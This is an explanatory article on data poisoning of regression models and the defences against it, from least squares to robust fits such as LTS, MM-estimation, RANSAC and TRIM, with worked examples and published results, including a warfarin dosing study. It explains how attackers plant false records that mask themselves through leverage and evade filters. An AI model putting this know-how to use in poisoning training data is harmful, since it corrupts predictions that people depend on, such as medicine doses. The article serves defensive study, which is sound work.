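# Defences against data poisoning in regression and forecasting models, and where they fail

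## Regression, poisoned training data and the kinds of defence

Data poisoning means planting false records in a model's training data so that the model makes errors that suit the attacker. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Regression models, which predict a number, face the same threat, and they help to set doses of medicine and manage power supply, as Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*.

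Attackers can insert false records through the ordinary sources of training data. According to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), industrial training data often come from partly trusted suppliers or from networked sensors that are easy to compromise. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, notes that repeatedly retraining a model on fresh data gives an attacker repeated chances to poison it. In its case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, an optimised attack changed the doses of three quarters of the patients by 93% on average.

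### Least squares and its penalties

A regression model starts from n records. Each record has one or more input values x (a patient's age and weight, say) and an output y (the dose). Linear regression approximates the output by a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b

A record's residual is its observed output minus the fitted model's prediction. Ordinary least squares picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. Dividing a sum of squared residuals by the number of records gives the mean squared error (MSE). The MSE on separate test data is the usual measure of how well the model predicts.

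Least squares is popular because it has an explicit formula and no method does better when the errors follow a bell curve. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, add that it is extremely sensitive to records that depart from the pattern of the majority. Because least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, one residual of 10 adds as much to that sum as a hundred residuals of 1.

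Two common variants add a penalty on large weights. With θ standing for w and b together, and D for the training data, all three methods minimise

L(D, θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ·Ω(w)

For ordinary least squares, Ω is zero. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, and LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts use these penalties to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data, and ridge also makes the computation more stable when inputs nearly duplicate one another. The penalties act on the weights and don't reduce any record's contribution to the first term, so they offer little protection against a false record.

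### What the attacker controls

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. In regression, an attacker may be able to alter outputs only, inputs only, or both. Jagielski and colleagues and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study the last case, which is the most general. The attacker adds p poisoned points to n clean ones and can give them any values within a permitted range. This is typically the range that the clean data already cover, because even a basic check would catch an impossible age or a negative price.

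The poisoning rate ε is p/(n+p), the poisoned share of the final training set. Some papers instead report the ratio p/n. Adding 25 poisoned points to 100 clean ones gives a ratio of 25% but a poisoning rate of 20%. Researchers disagree about how high a rate is realistic. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier studies seldom went above 20%, because they assumed an attacker can control only a small fraction of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets in a network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that a plant tends to buy its sensors from few suppliers, so many devices share the same flaw and an attacker who has compromised one can compromise others with almost no extra effort. The rate matters because several defences work well at 10% and badly at 30%.

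A white-box attacker knows the training data, which inputs the model uses, the learning method and the fitted parameters. A black-box attacker does not know the training data or the parameters, and approximates them using a substitute data set. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to study the worst case. These terms do not cover knowledge of the defence. A defence-aware attack exploits the particular defence in use. A stealthy attack does less damage than it could so that its poisoned points look ordinary, whatever the defence.

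A poisoning attack can be indiscriminate, aiming to raise the error on all inputs, or targeted, aiming to change the predictions for chosen inputs while leaving the rest intact. These are often called availability and integrity attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that operators can usually detect indiscriminate attacks by monitoring standard performance figures. It calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. In linear regression the two kinds are never fully separate, because all predictions share the same few weights and changing one prediction changes others too.

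Both goals fit one formula with two levels. Write D for the clean training data, D_p for the poisoned points and A for the damage that the attacker wants:

maximise over D_p: A(D_target, θ*), where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ) over θ

The inner level is ordinary training, in which the defender fits the model to all the records, including the false ones, and obtains θ*. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the false records so that this fit does the most harm on D_target. For an indiscriminate attack, D_target is a representative sample of clean data and A is usually the MSE; for a targeted attack, D_target holds only the inputs the attacker has chosen. The two levels are hard to solve together because every change to a false record changes the fit. In practice, researchers follow gradients to a local optimum, which may not be the worst attack, so a defence that survives their attacks may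 still fail against stronger ones.

The two cleverer kinds of attack change different levels of the formula. A defence-aware attacker replaces the inner level with the defended training procedure. A stealthy attacker changes only the outer level, subtracting a penalty for being conspicuous from the damage.

### Why a false number is harder to spot than a false label

In classification, a record's label is either right or wrong, so an attacker can falsify it only by changing it to another class. Early poisoning attacks on classifiers set a wrong label at the start, kept it fixed and adjusted only the inputs. Because regression outputs are continuous, Jagielski and colleagues could adjust each poisoned point's output along with its inputs, which made their attacks considerably stronger.

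The same freedom lets an attacker falsify records by small amounts. Suppose that a fifth of the house sales in a training set, otherwise typical, carry prices 5% too high. A least-squares fit with a constant term always reproduces the average recorded output, so its predictions across the training set rise by about 1% on average, yet no single price would look impossible to an auditor. Honest records are noisy as well. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) notes that even an analyst who knew the true coefficients could not always separate good records from bad, because the residuals of the two groups may overlap. A defence can therefore protect the fit without identifying the false records.

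### Six points, one of them false

Large errors can be hard to see too, as in this example with six points. Five clean records lie at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), with the input first and the output second. Least squares fits them exactly with the line y = x. An attacker adds one record at (20, 0), which makes the poisoning rate one sixth. Least squares on all six points gives f(x) = 3.26 − 0.13x. The slope falls from 1 to about −0.13, and the MSE on the five clean points rises from 0 to 2.57.

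| Record | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.13 | −2.13 | 0.26 |
| (2, 2) | 3.00 | −1.00 | 0.23 |
| (3, 3) | 2.87 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| (4, 4) | 2.74 | 1.26 | 0.18 |
| (5, 5) | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.17 |
| (20, 0), poisoned | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.97 |

The fit collapses because least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals. On the line y = x, the false record has a residual of −20, which adds 400 to that sum. The nearly flat line misses all six points, but its squared residuals add up to only 13.3.

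Looking for the largest residual will not find the poisoned point, whose residual is about 0.66 in size, smaller than those of four of the five clean points. A defender who repeatedly deletes the record with the largest residual and refits the model will remove (5, 5), (4, 4), (3, 3) and then (2, 2), leaving the poisoned point in the data.

The last column of the table explains why. Leverage is the pull that a record has on the fit because its input values lie far from the others. With one input and N records it equals

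h = 1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average input. It lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the outputs at all. Its link with the residual is exact: a record's residual equals 1 − h times its distance from the line that least squares would fit to the *other* records. The false record lies 20 below that line, but its leverage is 0.967, so only about 3.3% of the distance survives as a residual, and 3.3% of 20 is 0.66. An equally large error in the middle of the data would have been easy to find. A record at (3, −17) also lies 20 below the true line, but with a leverage of one sixth it keeps a residual of −16.7, while each clean point has one of 3.3.

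The poisoned points pull the fit towards themselves, so their own residuals look ordinary, which statisticians call masking. The same pull makes clean records such as (5, 5) look like outliers, which is called swamping. Both effects have long been known in least squares, and *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026) still opens with them. Ridge and LASSO penalties do not help here, because the poisoned data have a negative covariance between input and output, and the penalties can only shrink the resulting slope from −0.13 towards 0, whatever the value of λ.

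The defender could instead delete records with high leverage. A common rule of thumb flags any record with more than twice the average leverage, a threshold of 0.67 here, and it would flag (20, 0). It would also flag an honest record at (20, 20), which has the same leverage but lies exactly on the true line. Rousseeuw and Hubert call such a record a good leverage point, because it makes the fit more accurate. The rule is also less effective when false records come in groups. Two copies of (20, 0) have a leverage of 0.49 each, below the threshold of 0.57 for seven records, though two false records in seven is a poisoning rate of 29%.

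### Four families of defence

A defender's options against poisoning depend on the resources available. Cinà and colleagues list access to the training data, control over the training procedure, access to the model's parameters and, most valuable of all where it exists, a separate set of records known to be clean. The defences for regression fall into four families, though some methods belong to two.

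Sanitisation deletes suspicious records and then trains the model as usual. One early method, RONI, leaves out any record that makes the model less accurate when added. All sanitisation methods depend on poisoned records differing from clean ones in some way the filter can measure. As the six points show, the filter must also not measure records against a fit that the poison has already distorted. In its discussion of backdoors, NIST observes that sanitisation works better against attacks that control a large part of the data than against stealthy ones.

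Robust regression keeps suspicious records in the file and changes the fitting method so that a minority of bad records cannot move the result far. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, fits only the points with the smallest errors, and the user must specify how many points to leave out. Methods that evaluate whole records all require at least half of them to be clean, since otherwise the contamination could pass for the true pattern. An attacker who can tamper with single entries may reach that limit by altering only a small share of them. Centofanti and colleagues calculate that random errors in 1% of the entries of a table with 102 columns will affect 64% of its rows. Robust regression can also fail when most records are clean. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports that it could not withstand carefully crafted attacks on data with many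 inputs.

That paper's own defence, N-LID, is a form of anomaly scoring, in which the defender scores each record by how unusual it is and then rejects or gives less weight to the most unusual. N-LID needs no trusted data. It compares each record with its neighbours, so it relies on poisoned points standing apart from the records around them. Other methods need a trusted set. DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), for example, looks for the training records that most influence the error on a small clean sample. The attacker must not have reached that sample, and it must resemble the cases the model will meet in use.

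Certification provably limits the damage from false records without trying to find them. The prediction for a given input stays between a lower and an upper bound as long as the attacker has changed no more than a stated number of training records. Hammoudeh and Lowd obtain such guarantees from the median of many models, and the method in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) needs no assumption about the distribution of the data or the type of model. The guarantee still depends on the attacker staying within the stated number of changes, and a defender who wants it to cover more false records may have to accept wider bounds on the prediction.

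## Robust loss functions and high-breakdown fits: the star-cluster data

Robust regression is older than the research on poisoning, and its best-known test case involves no attacker. In *Robust Regression and Outlier Detection* (1987), Peter Rousseeuw and Annick Leroy plotted the logarithms of surface temperature and brightness for 47 stars in the cluster CYG OB1. R Documentation's *Hertzsprung-Russell Diagram Data of Star Cluster CYG OB1* describes two groups. The main sequence has 43 stars in a steep band, where hotter stars are brighter. The other four stars, 8.5% of the records, are giants, which are cool (about 3,000 kelvin, against some 26,000 for the median star) but among the brightest in the cluster. Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that the giants are correct observations of a different kind of star.

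*Robust Regression Examples*, in the SAS software manual, lists all 47 records and gives a least-squares slope of −0.413, which recalculating from the records confirms. On this line, hotter stars are fainter. Without the four giants, the slope is 2.05.

The giants are hard to find for the same reason as the false record in the six-point example. Each has a leverage of 0.19 or 0.20, compared with an average of 0.04, and their residuals lie between 0.38 and 0.94. The two largest residuals, −1.11 and −1.09, belong to stars 17 and 14, both on the main sequence.

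### Losses that grow more slowly

An obvious remedy is to count large residuals for less. M-estimators do this by minimising

Σ ρ(rᵢ/s)

where rᵢ is a residual, s is the typical size of the residuals and ρ is a loss function. The scale s is needed because a residual is only large by comparison with the others. A common choice is the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745, which equals the standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve. With u = r/s, and with ψ for the slope of ρ, the four usual losses are:

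- Squared: ρ(u) = u²/2 and ψ(u) = u.
- Absolute: ρ(u) = |u|, and ψ(u) is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of u.
- Huber: ρ(u) = u²/2 and ψ(u) = u as long as |u| ≤ k. Beyond k, ρ(u) = k|u| − k²/2 and ψ(u) stays at +k or −k.
- Tukey: ρ(u) = (c²/6)·(1 − (1 − u²/c²)³) and ψ(u) = u(1 − u²/c²)² as long as |u| ≤ c. Beyond c, ρ(u) stays at c²/6 and ψ(u) is zero.

statsmodels' *M-Estimators for Robust Linear Modeling*, from the documentation of a Python library, uses k = 1.345 and c = 4.685. The program starts from an ordinary fit, computes the residuals and s, gives every record the weight ψ(u)/u, fits a weighted least-squares line and repeats this until the line stops moving. Under Huber's loss a record keeps its full weight of 1 up to the cutoff, after which the weight falls as k/|u|. Under Tukey's loss the weight declines from the start and reaches zero at c.

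Huber's loss works well on the library's own example, in which income and education predict the prestige of 45 occupations. Ministers of religion earn little but have high prestige, so they have the largest residual. Huber's loss cuts their weight to 0.34, and the coefficient on income rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

### Why a cap on the residual is not enough

At the minimum of the total loss, the derivatives with respect to the slope and the constant are both zero. For a single input this gives two estimating equations:

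Σ ψ(rᵢ/s)·xᵢ = 0 and Σ ψ(rᵢ/s) = 0

A record's pull on the slope is therefore ψ(r)x, where r is its residual and x is its input. Huber's loss caps |ψ| at k and the absolute loss caps it at 1, but neither limits x.

The six-point example has clean records at (1, 1) to (5, 5) and a false one at (20, 0). On the true line, y = x, the clean residuals are zero and the false record contributes −20k to the slope equation. The clean records cannot balance this, because they would contribute at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)k = 15k even if all five had residuals beyond the cutoff. The line has to tilt towards the false record until ψ of its residual is at most three quarters of k in size, where Huber's loss is identical to the squared loss.

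With the absolute loss, the fitted line must pass exactly through the false record, because ψ can be smaller than 1 in size only where the residual is zero. The best such line also passes through (3, 3) and has a total absolute error of about 7.1. The true line has a total of 20, all of it from the false record, so minimising the absolute error selects the wrong line.

The same failure occurs with the star data. The least-squares residuals give s = 0.71 and therefore a Huber cutoff of 0.95, just above the largest residual among the giants. So all four giants keep their full weight, and Huber's loss reduces the weight of stars 14 and 17 instead. The slope ends at about −0.43, slightly worse than with least squares. SAS notes that the giants greatly affect the absolute-loss fit too. This matters in practice because Huber's loss is the default for robust linear models in statsmodels as of August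 2026. The cap is far more useful against an attacker who can falsify only outputs and has no extreme inputs to exploit.

Tukey's loss can ignore a bad record completely, whatever its input, but the result depends on the line from which the program starts. With s fixed at 1, the line y = x satisfies both estimating equations exactly, because the false record lies beyond c and has a ψ of zero, but it is not the only solution. If the program starts from the least-squares line, the false record gets a weight of 0.96 and the honest record (5, 5) only 0.55, and repeating the procedure leaves the slope at about −0.14.

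### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that can carry an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For least squares it follows directly from the formula for the slope:

slope = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)·yᵢ / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Changing one output yⱼ by an amount t changes the slope by t·(xⱼ − x̄)/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², which grows without limit as t grows. If xⱼ equals the average input, the slope does not change, but the constant does, also without limit. In the six-point example, lowering the false output by 1 lowers the slope by 0.056, so a record at (20, −1000) would produce a slope of −56.6. Because one record out of N is enough to do this, the breakdown point is 1/N, which is effectively 0% in a large data set.

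The absolute loss and Huber's loss resist an extreme output at an ordinary input. Rousseeuw and Hubert point out that their breakdown point in regression is also 0%, because one record with an extreme input can still pull the fitted line arbitrarily far. Early methods that gave extreme inputs less weight had a positive breakdown point, but it shrank towards zero as the number of input variables grew. The highest possible breakdown point is about 50%.

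### Fitting the majority: least median and least trimmed squares

Two methods that Rousseeuw introduced in 1984 come close to that limit. Least median of squares (LMS) minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. With one input, this means finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half the points. Points outside the strip do not affect the result.

No formula gives the best line under the median criterion, so the program has to search for it. It draws a line through two records, computes all the residuals, notes the middle one and moves on to the next pair. The 47 stars form 1,081 pairs, of which 45 share a temperature and define no usable line. SAS tries them all and finds that the best line passes through stars 2 and 29. After an adjustment to the constant, the line has a slope of 3.97 and 25 stars lie within 0.26 of it. With more inputs, each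 trial needs more records, and trying every combination soon becomes impractical.

Least trimmed squares (LTS) minimises the sum of the h smallest of the N squared residuals, where the user chooses h. If h is about half the records, the breakdown point is about 50%. A larger h lowers it to roughly (N − h)/N, so keeping three quarters of the records protects against about a quarter of them being false. In the six-point example, any four clean records lie exactly on y = x, so their squared residuals sum to zero and the fit excludes the false record.

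Checking every subset is again out of the question. There are about 15 trillion ways to choose 25 stars out of 47. The usual algorithm, FAST-LTS, proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a line to a very small random sample.
2. Compute the residuals of all the records and keep the h records with the smallest.
3. Fit least squares to those h records, and repeat from step 2 until the selection no longer changes.
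4. Start again from many other random samples and keep the result with the lowest sum.

Step 3 cannot increase the sum, but it may stop at a selection that is only locally optimal, which is why the algorithm needs so many starts. On the star data, SAS gives a slope of 4.22 with h = 25.

Both methods use only part of the information in clean data, so they usually serve as a first stage. The program then discards every record whose residual from the robust line exceeds a set multiple of the robust scale, commonly 2.5, and fits ordinary least squares to the rest. For the stars, this second stage removes the four giants along with stars 7 and 9, and the slope becomes 3.05.

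### MM-estimation

MM-estimation, which Victor Yohai published in 1987, aims to combine high resistance to bad records with a precision close to that of least squares. It begins with an S-estimate, the line whose residuals have the smallest robust scale, a measure of spread in which residuals beyond a certain size all count the same. The S-estimate can withstand almost half the records being bad, but it is imprecise. The program then fixes s at the scale of that fit and minimises Tukey's loss, starting from the S-estimate. The robust start steers the search away from solutions like the nearly flat line in the six-point example, and the fixed scale prevents bad records from widening the cutoff that should exclude them.

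Acitas, Filzmoser and Senoglu (2020), in *A Robust Adaptive Modified Maximum Likelihood Estimator for the Linear Regression Model*, applied these methods to the stars. The S-estimate has a slope of 3.29 and a scale of 0.47, well below the 0.71 estimated from the least-squares residuals. Measured in units of the S-estimate's scale, the giants lie 6 to 7.2 above the MM line, beyond Tukey's cutoff of 4.685, so they have zero weight. The MM slope is 2.25. RDocumentation, an online collection of R manuals, gives a similar slope of about 2.2, with four outliers.

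Another estimator, AMML, limits the effect of large residuals but not of extreme inputs. Although it started from an LTS fit or an S-estimate, its slope fell back to between 0.34 and 0.38.

| Fit to the 47 stars | Slope |
|---|---|
| Huber's loss | −0.43 |
| Least squares | −0.41 |
| AMML | 0.34 to 0.38 |
| Least squares without the giants | 2.05 |
| MM-estimate | 2.25 |
| Least squares after removal of outliers by LMS or LTS | 3.05 |
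| S-estimate | 3.29 |
| LMS | 3.97 |
| LTS, h = 25 | 4.22 |

Every high-breakdown fit has the right sign, but the slopes differ by a factor of almost two. Stars 7 and 9 account for some of this difference. Star 7 lies between the main sequence and the giants, and it has a leverage of 0.34 among the 43 stars that remain after the giants are removed. Removing star 7 as well raises the least-squares slope from 2.05 to 2.80, and removing star 9 too raises it to 3.05, the value in the table. In the MM-estimate, star 7 keeps about two thirds of its weight, so the slope stays near 2. The data do not show which treatment is right, and a careful attacker would plant just this kind of borderline record.

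### The price on clean data

In simulations by Acitas and colleagues, these methods were less precise than least squares on clean data. With 200 records, one input and normally distributed errors, the average squared error of the slope was 0.0051 for least squares, 0.0053 for MM-estimation, 0.0074 for LTS and 0.0162 for the S-estimate. Because this error is inversely proportional to the number of records, LTS needs about 45% more data than least squares for the same precision, and the S-estimate needs more than three times as much. The LTS figure probably includes the second stage, since the LTS slope they report for the stars matches the 3.05 in the table.

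MM-estimation loses almost no accuracy compared with least squares in this case, but it loses more when records are scarce. With 20 inputs and 50 records, its squared error was 38% above that of least squares, while the error of LTS was almost two and a half times as large.

### RANSAC

Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles proposed random sample consensus (RANSAC) in computer vision in 1981. It randomly draws just enough records to determine a model (two for a line), fits the model exactly and counts how many of the other records lie within a set tolerance of it. After many draws, it takes the model with the most such records and refits it to them. In the six-point example, with a tolerance of 0.5, any two clean records give the line y = x, and all five clean records lie within the tolerance of it. When a line is drawn through the false record and a clean one, only those two records lie within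 the tolerance.

The method needs at least one draw without bad records. If a share ε of the records is bad and each draw takes m of them, a draw is clean with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. To get a clean draw with 99% certainty, the program needs about

log(0.01) / log(1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ)

draws. At a poisoning rate of 20%, five draws suffice for a line. A model with 20 inputs and a constant needs about 500, and one with 100 inputs about 28 billion. LMS and LTS face the same difficulty when they start from random samples.

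Even when RANSAC draws a sample with no poisoned records, it can fit a poor model, because two honest but noisy records that lie close together can define a very poor line. A tight tolerance also makes RANSAC discard honest records, while a generous one lets poisoned points inside it count as fully as clean ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested both RANSAC and Huber's loss against deliberate poisoning, and TRIM was more accurate than either.

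### A finite error can still be large

A breakdown point of 50% means that no minority of bad records can make the error *unlimited*. In LTS, if h is more than half the records and fewer than half are poisoned, every selection of h records includes some clean ones, and the line has to stay within a bounded distance of those. The line may still be wrong if the selection consists of the poisoned points and the clean records that lie near the line those points define.

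This happened at a poisoning rate of 20% in the simulations by Acitas and colleagues. The true slope was 1, and they replaced ten of 50 records with copies of a single false record at (5, −5), which lies on the line y = −x. The average squared error of the slope was 0.91 for MM-estimation, 1.05 for the S-estimate and 1.98 for LTS. Always guessing a slope of zero would have given an error of 1. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the errors were 0.05, 0.09 and 0.11.

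A rough calculation, assuming that LTS keeps 25 records, explains its result. On the true line, the squared residuals of the 25 closest of the 40 clean records add up to about 6. On the false line, the ten copies add nothing and the 15 closest clean records also add up to about 6. The two lines are practically tied, so LTS should end up near the wrong one in about half of the runs. Each such run has a squared error of about 4, because the slope is −1 instead of 1, so the average should be about 2, close to the measured 1.98. With 200 records and the same share of false ones, the error was no lower, at 2.15.

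MM-estimation did worse with more inputs. With 20 inputs and 200 records, 20% of them false, the squared error summed over all the weights was 1.51 for MM-estimation, 2.06 for LTS and 2.29 for the S-estimate. Setting every weight to zero would again have given an error of 1.

Acitas and colleagues' own method, RAMML, also reduces the weight of records whose inputs lie far from the centre of the data. In a test with ten inputs and 200 records, 20% of them false, it reduced the error to about 0.1 when the false records had the value 10 in every input. When the value was 5, the error was almost 1, because the false records were nearer the centre and kept more of their weight.

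That result is the more relevant one for poisoning. An attacker who must stay within the range of plausible values can do only bounded damage to any of these fits, including least squares, so the breakdown point is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. A high breakdown point means that a single absurd record can't ruin the fit. Against an attacker who places records at a moderate distance and makes them consistent with one another, the defender needs to know the size of the error at a given poisoning rate.

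### Kernel regression and local majorities

The methods so far fit one line to all the records. Kernel regression assumes no formula for the relationship. It predicts the output at a point x by averaging the outputs of the training records within a distance h, called the bandwidth, usually giving closer records more weight. A single extreme output can badly distort this average. In *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, Zhao and Wan (2024) replace the average with the value that minimises the weighted sum of Huber losses over the same neighbours.

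In this setting the attacker knows everything, including the true function and the defence, and can change the outputs of up to q of the N records arbitrarily. The attacker cannot change the inputs, so there is no leverage to exploit, and capping the residuals is a sensible remedy. But the attacker can choose where to strike, so a poisoning rate that is small overall can be very large in a small region. With d inputs, roughly N·hᵈ records lie close to any given point. If the attacker falsifies q of them, the local estimate shifts by about T·q/(N·hᵈ), where T is the Huber cutoff, and it fails completely once the false outputs form a local majority.

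Zhao and Wan illustrate this with 10,000 records of a noisy sine wave and a bandwidth of 0.05. When the attacker falsified 500 outputs, half around one peak and half around the trough, the false outputs were a minority in both places and the Huber estimate followed the true curve well. When the attacker falsified 2,000 outputs, or 20% of the records, false outputs were the majority in both places and the estimate showed a large spike at each.

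Zhao and Wan's correction uses the surrounding estimates, which are still sound. It assumes that the true function cannot change faster than a given rate, and it replaces the estimate with the function that respects this limit and has the smallest total absolute difference from the original estimate. Squared differences would penalise a large departure from the spike too heavily and so preserve part of the spike. They prove that the corrected estimate has the lowest error that any method could guarantee, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of N.

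In their simulations, with up to half of the outputs falsified, the corrected estimate performed well against random, one-sided and concentrated attacks, while the plain Huber estimate failed against the concentrated ones. Two older methods did worse. One takes the median of estimates from 20 random groups of records, and it did no better than ordinary kernel regression because poisoned records end up in every group. The other trims a fixed share of the highest and lowest outputs everywhere, although the share that is false varies from place to place.

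The correction requires a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and Zhao and Wan intend it mainly for problems with few. It also depends on the true function being smooth, since it cannot distinguish a genuine narrow peak from a spike created by an attacker.

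## TRIM: fitting only the points with the smallest errors

The breakdown point does not measure how much error an attacker can cause with a given share of the records. Jagielski and colleagues measured this for ridge regression and LASSO, both without a defence and with five defences, including their own method, TRIM, which extends least trimmed squares to models with a penalty.

Jagielski and colleagues used three public data sets. With the first, which covers 5,700 patients, they predicted the weekly dose of warfarin from patients' genes, other medicines and personal details. With the other two, they predicted the interest rates of loans on the lending platform Lending Club and the sale prices of 1,460 houses. They turned each categorical variable, such as the purpose of a loan, into columns of zeros and ones, which gave 167 inputs for the patients, 89 for the loans and 275 for the houses.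 They also rescaled every column, including the output, to run from 0 to 1. For the attacks, they took 1,400 records from each set and used poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. They split the data into thirds for training, validation and testing, and averaged the results over five runs.

### The damage without a defence

Jagielski and colleagues tried several versions of their optimised attack and used the most damaging one for each model and data set. In the worst case, the attack raised the MSE to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

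On house prices, the attack gave LASSO an MSE of 0.369. Since the outputs run from 0 to 1, the typical error was about 0.61, or 61% of the gap between the cheapest and most expensive houses. The attack reached this MSE at a poisoning rate of 12%, and raising the rate to 20% did not increase it. An older attack, adapted from research on classifiers, reached only 0.054 at 20%. The loan data were harder to damage, with an MSE of 0.038 at 20%. Jagielski and colleagues suspect this is because a linear model does not fit interest rates closely. A model trained on clean data already has a large error there, and the honest records are so spread out that false ones cannot lie as far from them.

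For the warfarin patients, they compared each dose predicted by the clean model with the dose predicted after an attack at a poisoning rate of 20%:

| Share of patients | Smallest change in dose, ridge | Smallest change in dose, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

Under LASSO, the median change was 139%, and a tenth of the patients had changes of 359% or more. Jagielski and colleagues describe the 93% as an average for three quarters of the patients, but their table lists quantiles, so 93% is the smallest change in that group. An increase of 139% would raise the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the patients still had changes of about 75% or more.

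Keeping the training data secret would not have helped much. When the attacker prepared the false records using a substitute data set, the optimised attack caused between 0.48 and 1.78 times as much error as it did with the real data, and slightly more in five of six cases.

### The algorithm line by line

TRIM receives N records and the number p of poisoned points among them, so it knows that n = N − p records are clean, but not which ones. It then proceeds as follows:

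1. Pick n of the N records at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Compute the residuals of all N records under this fit, including those left out, and select the n records with the smallest.
4. Fit the model to this selection and note its loss, R.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until R is the same as in the previous round, and return the last fit.

Step 3 covers all N records in every round, so a record that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next. A filter that deletes records one by one cannot restore a record it removed by mistake.

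The loop always ends because, as in FAST-LTS, no round can increase the loss and there are only finitely many ways to select n records. In the tests, TRIM took a few dozen rounds at most.

Jagielski and colleagues accept that TRIM may keep some poisoned points, but argue that these must lie close to the honest records and so do little damage. This is plausible if the distance is measured from the true line. However, TRIM measures it from the current fit, which the poisoned points may already have pulled towards themselves.

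### The same loop as least trimmed squares, with fewer starts

Without a penalty, TRIM has the same objective as least trimmed squares (LTS) with h = n. LTS programs usually use a more cautious h. The LTS routine in PhysioNet's *ECG-Kit 1.0*, a toolkit for analysing heart signals, keeps about three quarters of the records by default, whereas TRIM keeps as many records as there are clean ones.

The loop also predates TRIM. It is what *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* calls the "concentration step" of FAST-LTS. In the corrected version of their paper, Jagielski and colleagues cite Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets* (2006) as an example of the trimmed losses that inspired TRIM. They say their contribution is applying the idea to penalised regression under attack and testing it on real data.

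In practice, TRIM differs from FAST-LTS mainly in how it starts. TRIM starts once, from a random selection of n records. RobPy, a Python library of robust methods, runs FAST-LTS from 500 small random samples by default, applies two concentration steps to each and keeps the ten best results.

A selection that large almost always contains poison. If 20 of 100 records are poisoned, a random draw of 80 has about a 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ chance of containing no poison, whereas a random draw of two has a 64% chance. TRIM therefore begins with a distorted fit that later iterations have to correct.

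As with RANSAC, small samples lose much of this advantage when there are many inputs. Ordinary least squares on the house prices would need samples of 276 records, which would almost never be free of poisoned records. Ridge and LASSO can work with fewer records, though not well.

TRIM is fast enough for a defender to run it from many different starting subsets and keep the fit with the lowest loss. One run took an average of 0.02 seconds on the house price data, so 500 runs would take about ten seconds.

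### Test results, before and after a correction

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with Huber's loss, RANSAC, RONI and a robust method by Chen and colleagues. They tried several settings for the other methods and also used the number of poisoned points in RANSAC's rule for accepting a model.

RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) comes from research on spam filters. It tests each record by training one model with the record and one without, then comparing the two on a small validation sample. This can work for spam, where a single email from an attacker, containing every word in the dictionary, may noticeably affect the filter. In regression, each of a hundred false records may have too small an effect to notice. The validation sample, which had 50 records in these tests, may also contain poisoned points.

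Jagielski and colleagues first reported the following results for ridge regression on house prices:

- The attack raised the MSE to 60.22 times that of the clean model.
- Huber's loss made the undefended error another 3.28 times larger, which is almost 200 times the clean error.
- RONI made the undefended error 18% larger.
- RANSAC reduced the error, but only to 4.66 times the clean error.
- TRIM stayed within 1% of the clean model, as it did for ridge and LASSO on all three data sets.

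The result for TRIM is no longer valid. Jagielski and colleagues explain in a corrected version that a bug in their TRIM code had produced "inaccurately good results". Over all attacks and data sets, the median increase in MSE with TRIM is now 6.1%, and a fifth of the attacks increase MSE by more than 27.2%. When p/n is 12%, the MSE is always below 1.46 times the clean model's, but at 20% it reaches 2.39 times on one data set. The correction mentions only TRIM, so the figures for the other methods on house prices presumably remain valid.

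TRIM's largest reported advantages over its competitors also shrank:

| Competitor | Its MSE divided by TRIM's, first version | Its MSE divided by TRIM's, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's loss | 1,295 | 132 |
| RANSAC | 75 | 17.5 |
| RONI | 71 | 20.3 |

The corrected version shows how the competing defences fail using LASSO on the warfarin data, where the attack raises the MSE to 19.74 times the clean value at p/n = 20%. RONI makes this about 8% worse. RANSAC increases the error by a factor of 1.79, though it is unclear whether that is relative to the clean model or the undefended one. The factor of 2,781 given for Huber's loss is hard to believe. If it referred to the same data as the 132 in the table, TRIM's error would have to be at least 21 times the clean error, far above the reported maximum of 2.39. It is more certain that Huber's loss can increase the error than by how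 much, since it often did worse than no defence.

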